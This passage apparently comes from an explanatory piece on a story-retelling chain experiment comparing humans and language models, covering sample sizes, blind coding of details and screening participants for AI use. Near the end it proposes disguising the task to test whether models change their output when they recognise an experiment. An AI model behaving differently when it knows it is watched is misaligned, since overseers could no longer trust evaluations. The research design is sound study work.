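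The experiment would also need enough chains. Suppose that after five retellings, one group keeps 47% of expected details but only 33% of surprising ones, while the other group shows no such gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 380 details of each kind per group. With six of each kind in a story, each group would need about 64 chains, or 320 people if each person retells one story. The real number would be higher, because details in the same chain tend to survive or disappear together.

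Judges would mark each detail as kept, missing, changed to the expected version or changed in some other way, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the text. An overall similarity score could not show whether a tractor had been left out or changed to a car.

Researchers would also need to make sure human participants didn't use AI. Li and colleagues blocked pasting, recorded typing and asked participants about AI use. They removed 40 of 467 stories, including later versions that built on suspicious ones. Several people in different chains had written about a dragon and a world without pain, which suggested a common outside source.

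After the chains end, the researchers could ask the models what the experiment was about. In some chains, they could also disguise the task as an ordinary office message to test whether recognizing the experiment changes the results.

If the tractor disappeared faster than the car when people retold the text from memory, but not when they could see it, memory would be the likely cause of the human pattern. If the tractor also disappeared faster in the models' chains, with the text in view, the models would then show the same pattern for a different reason.
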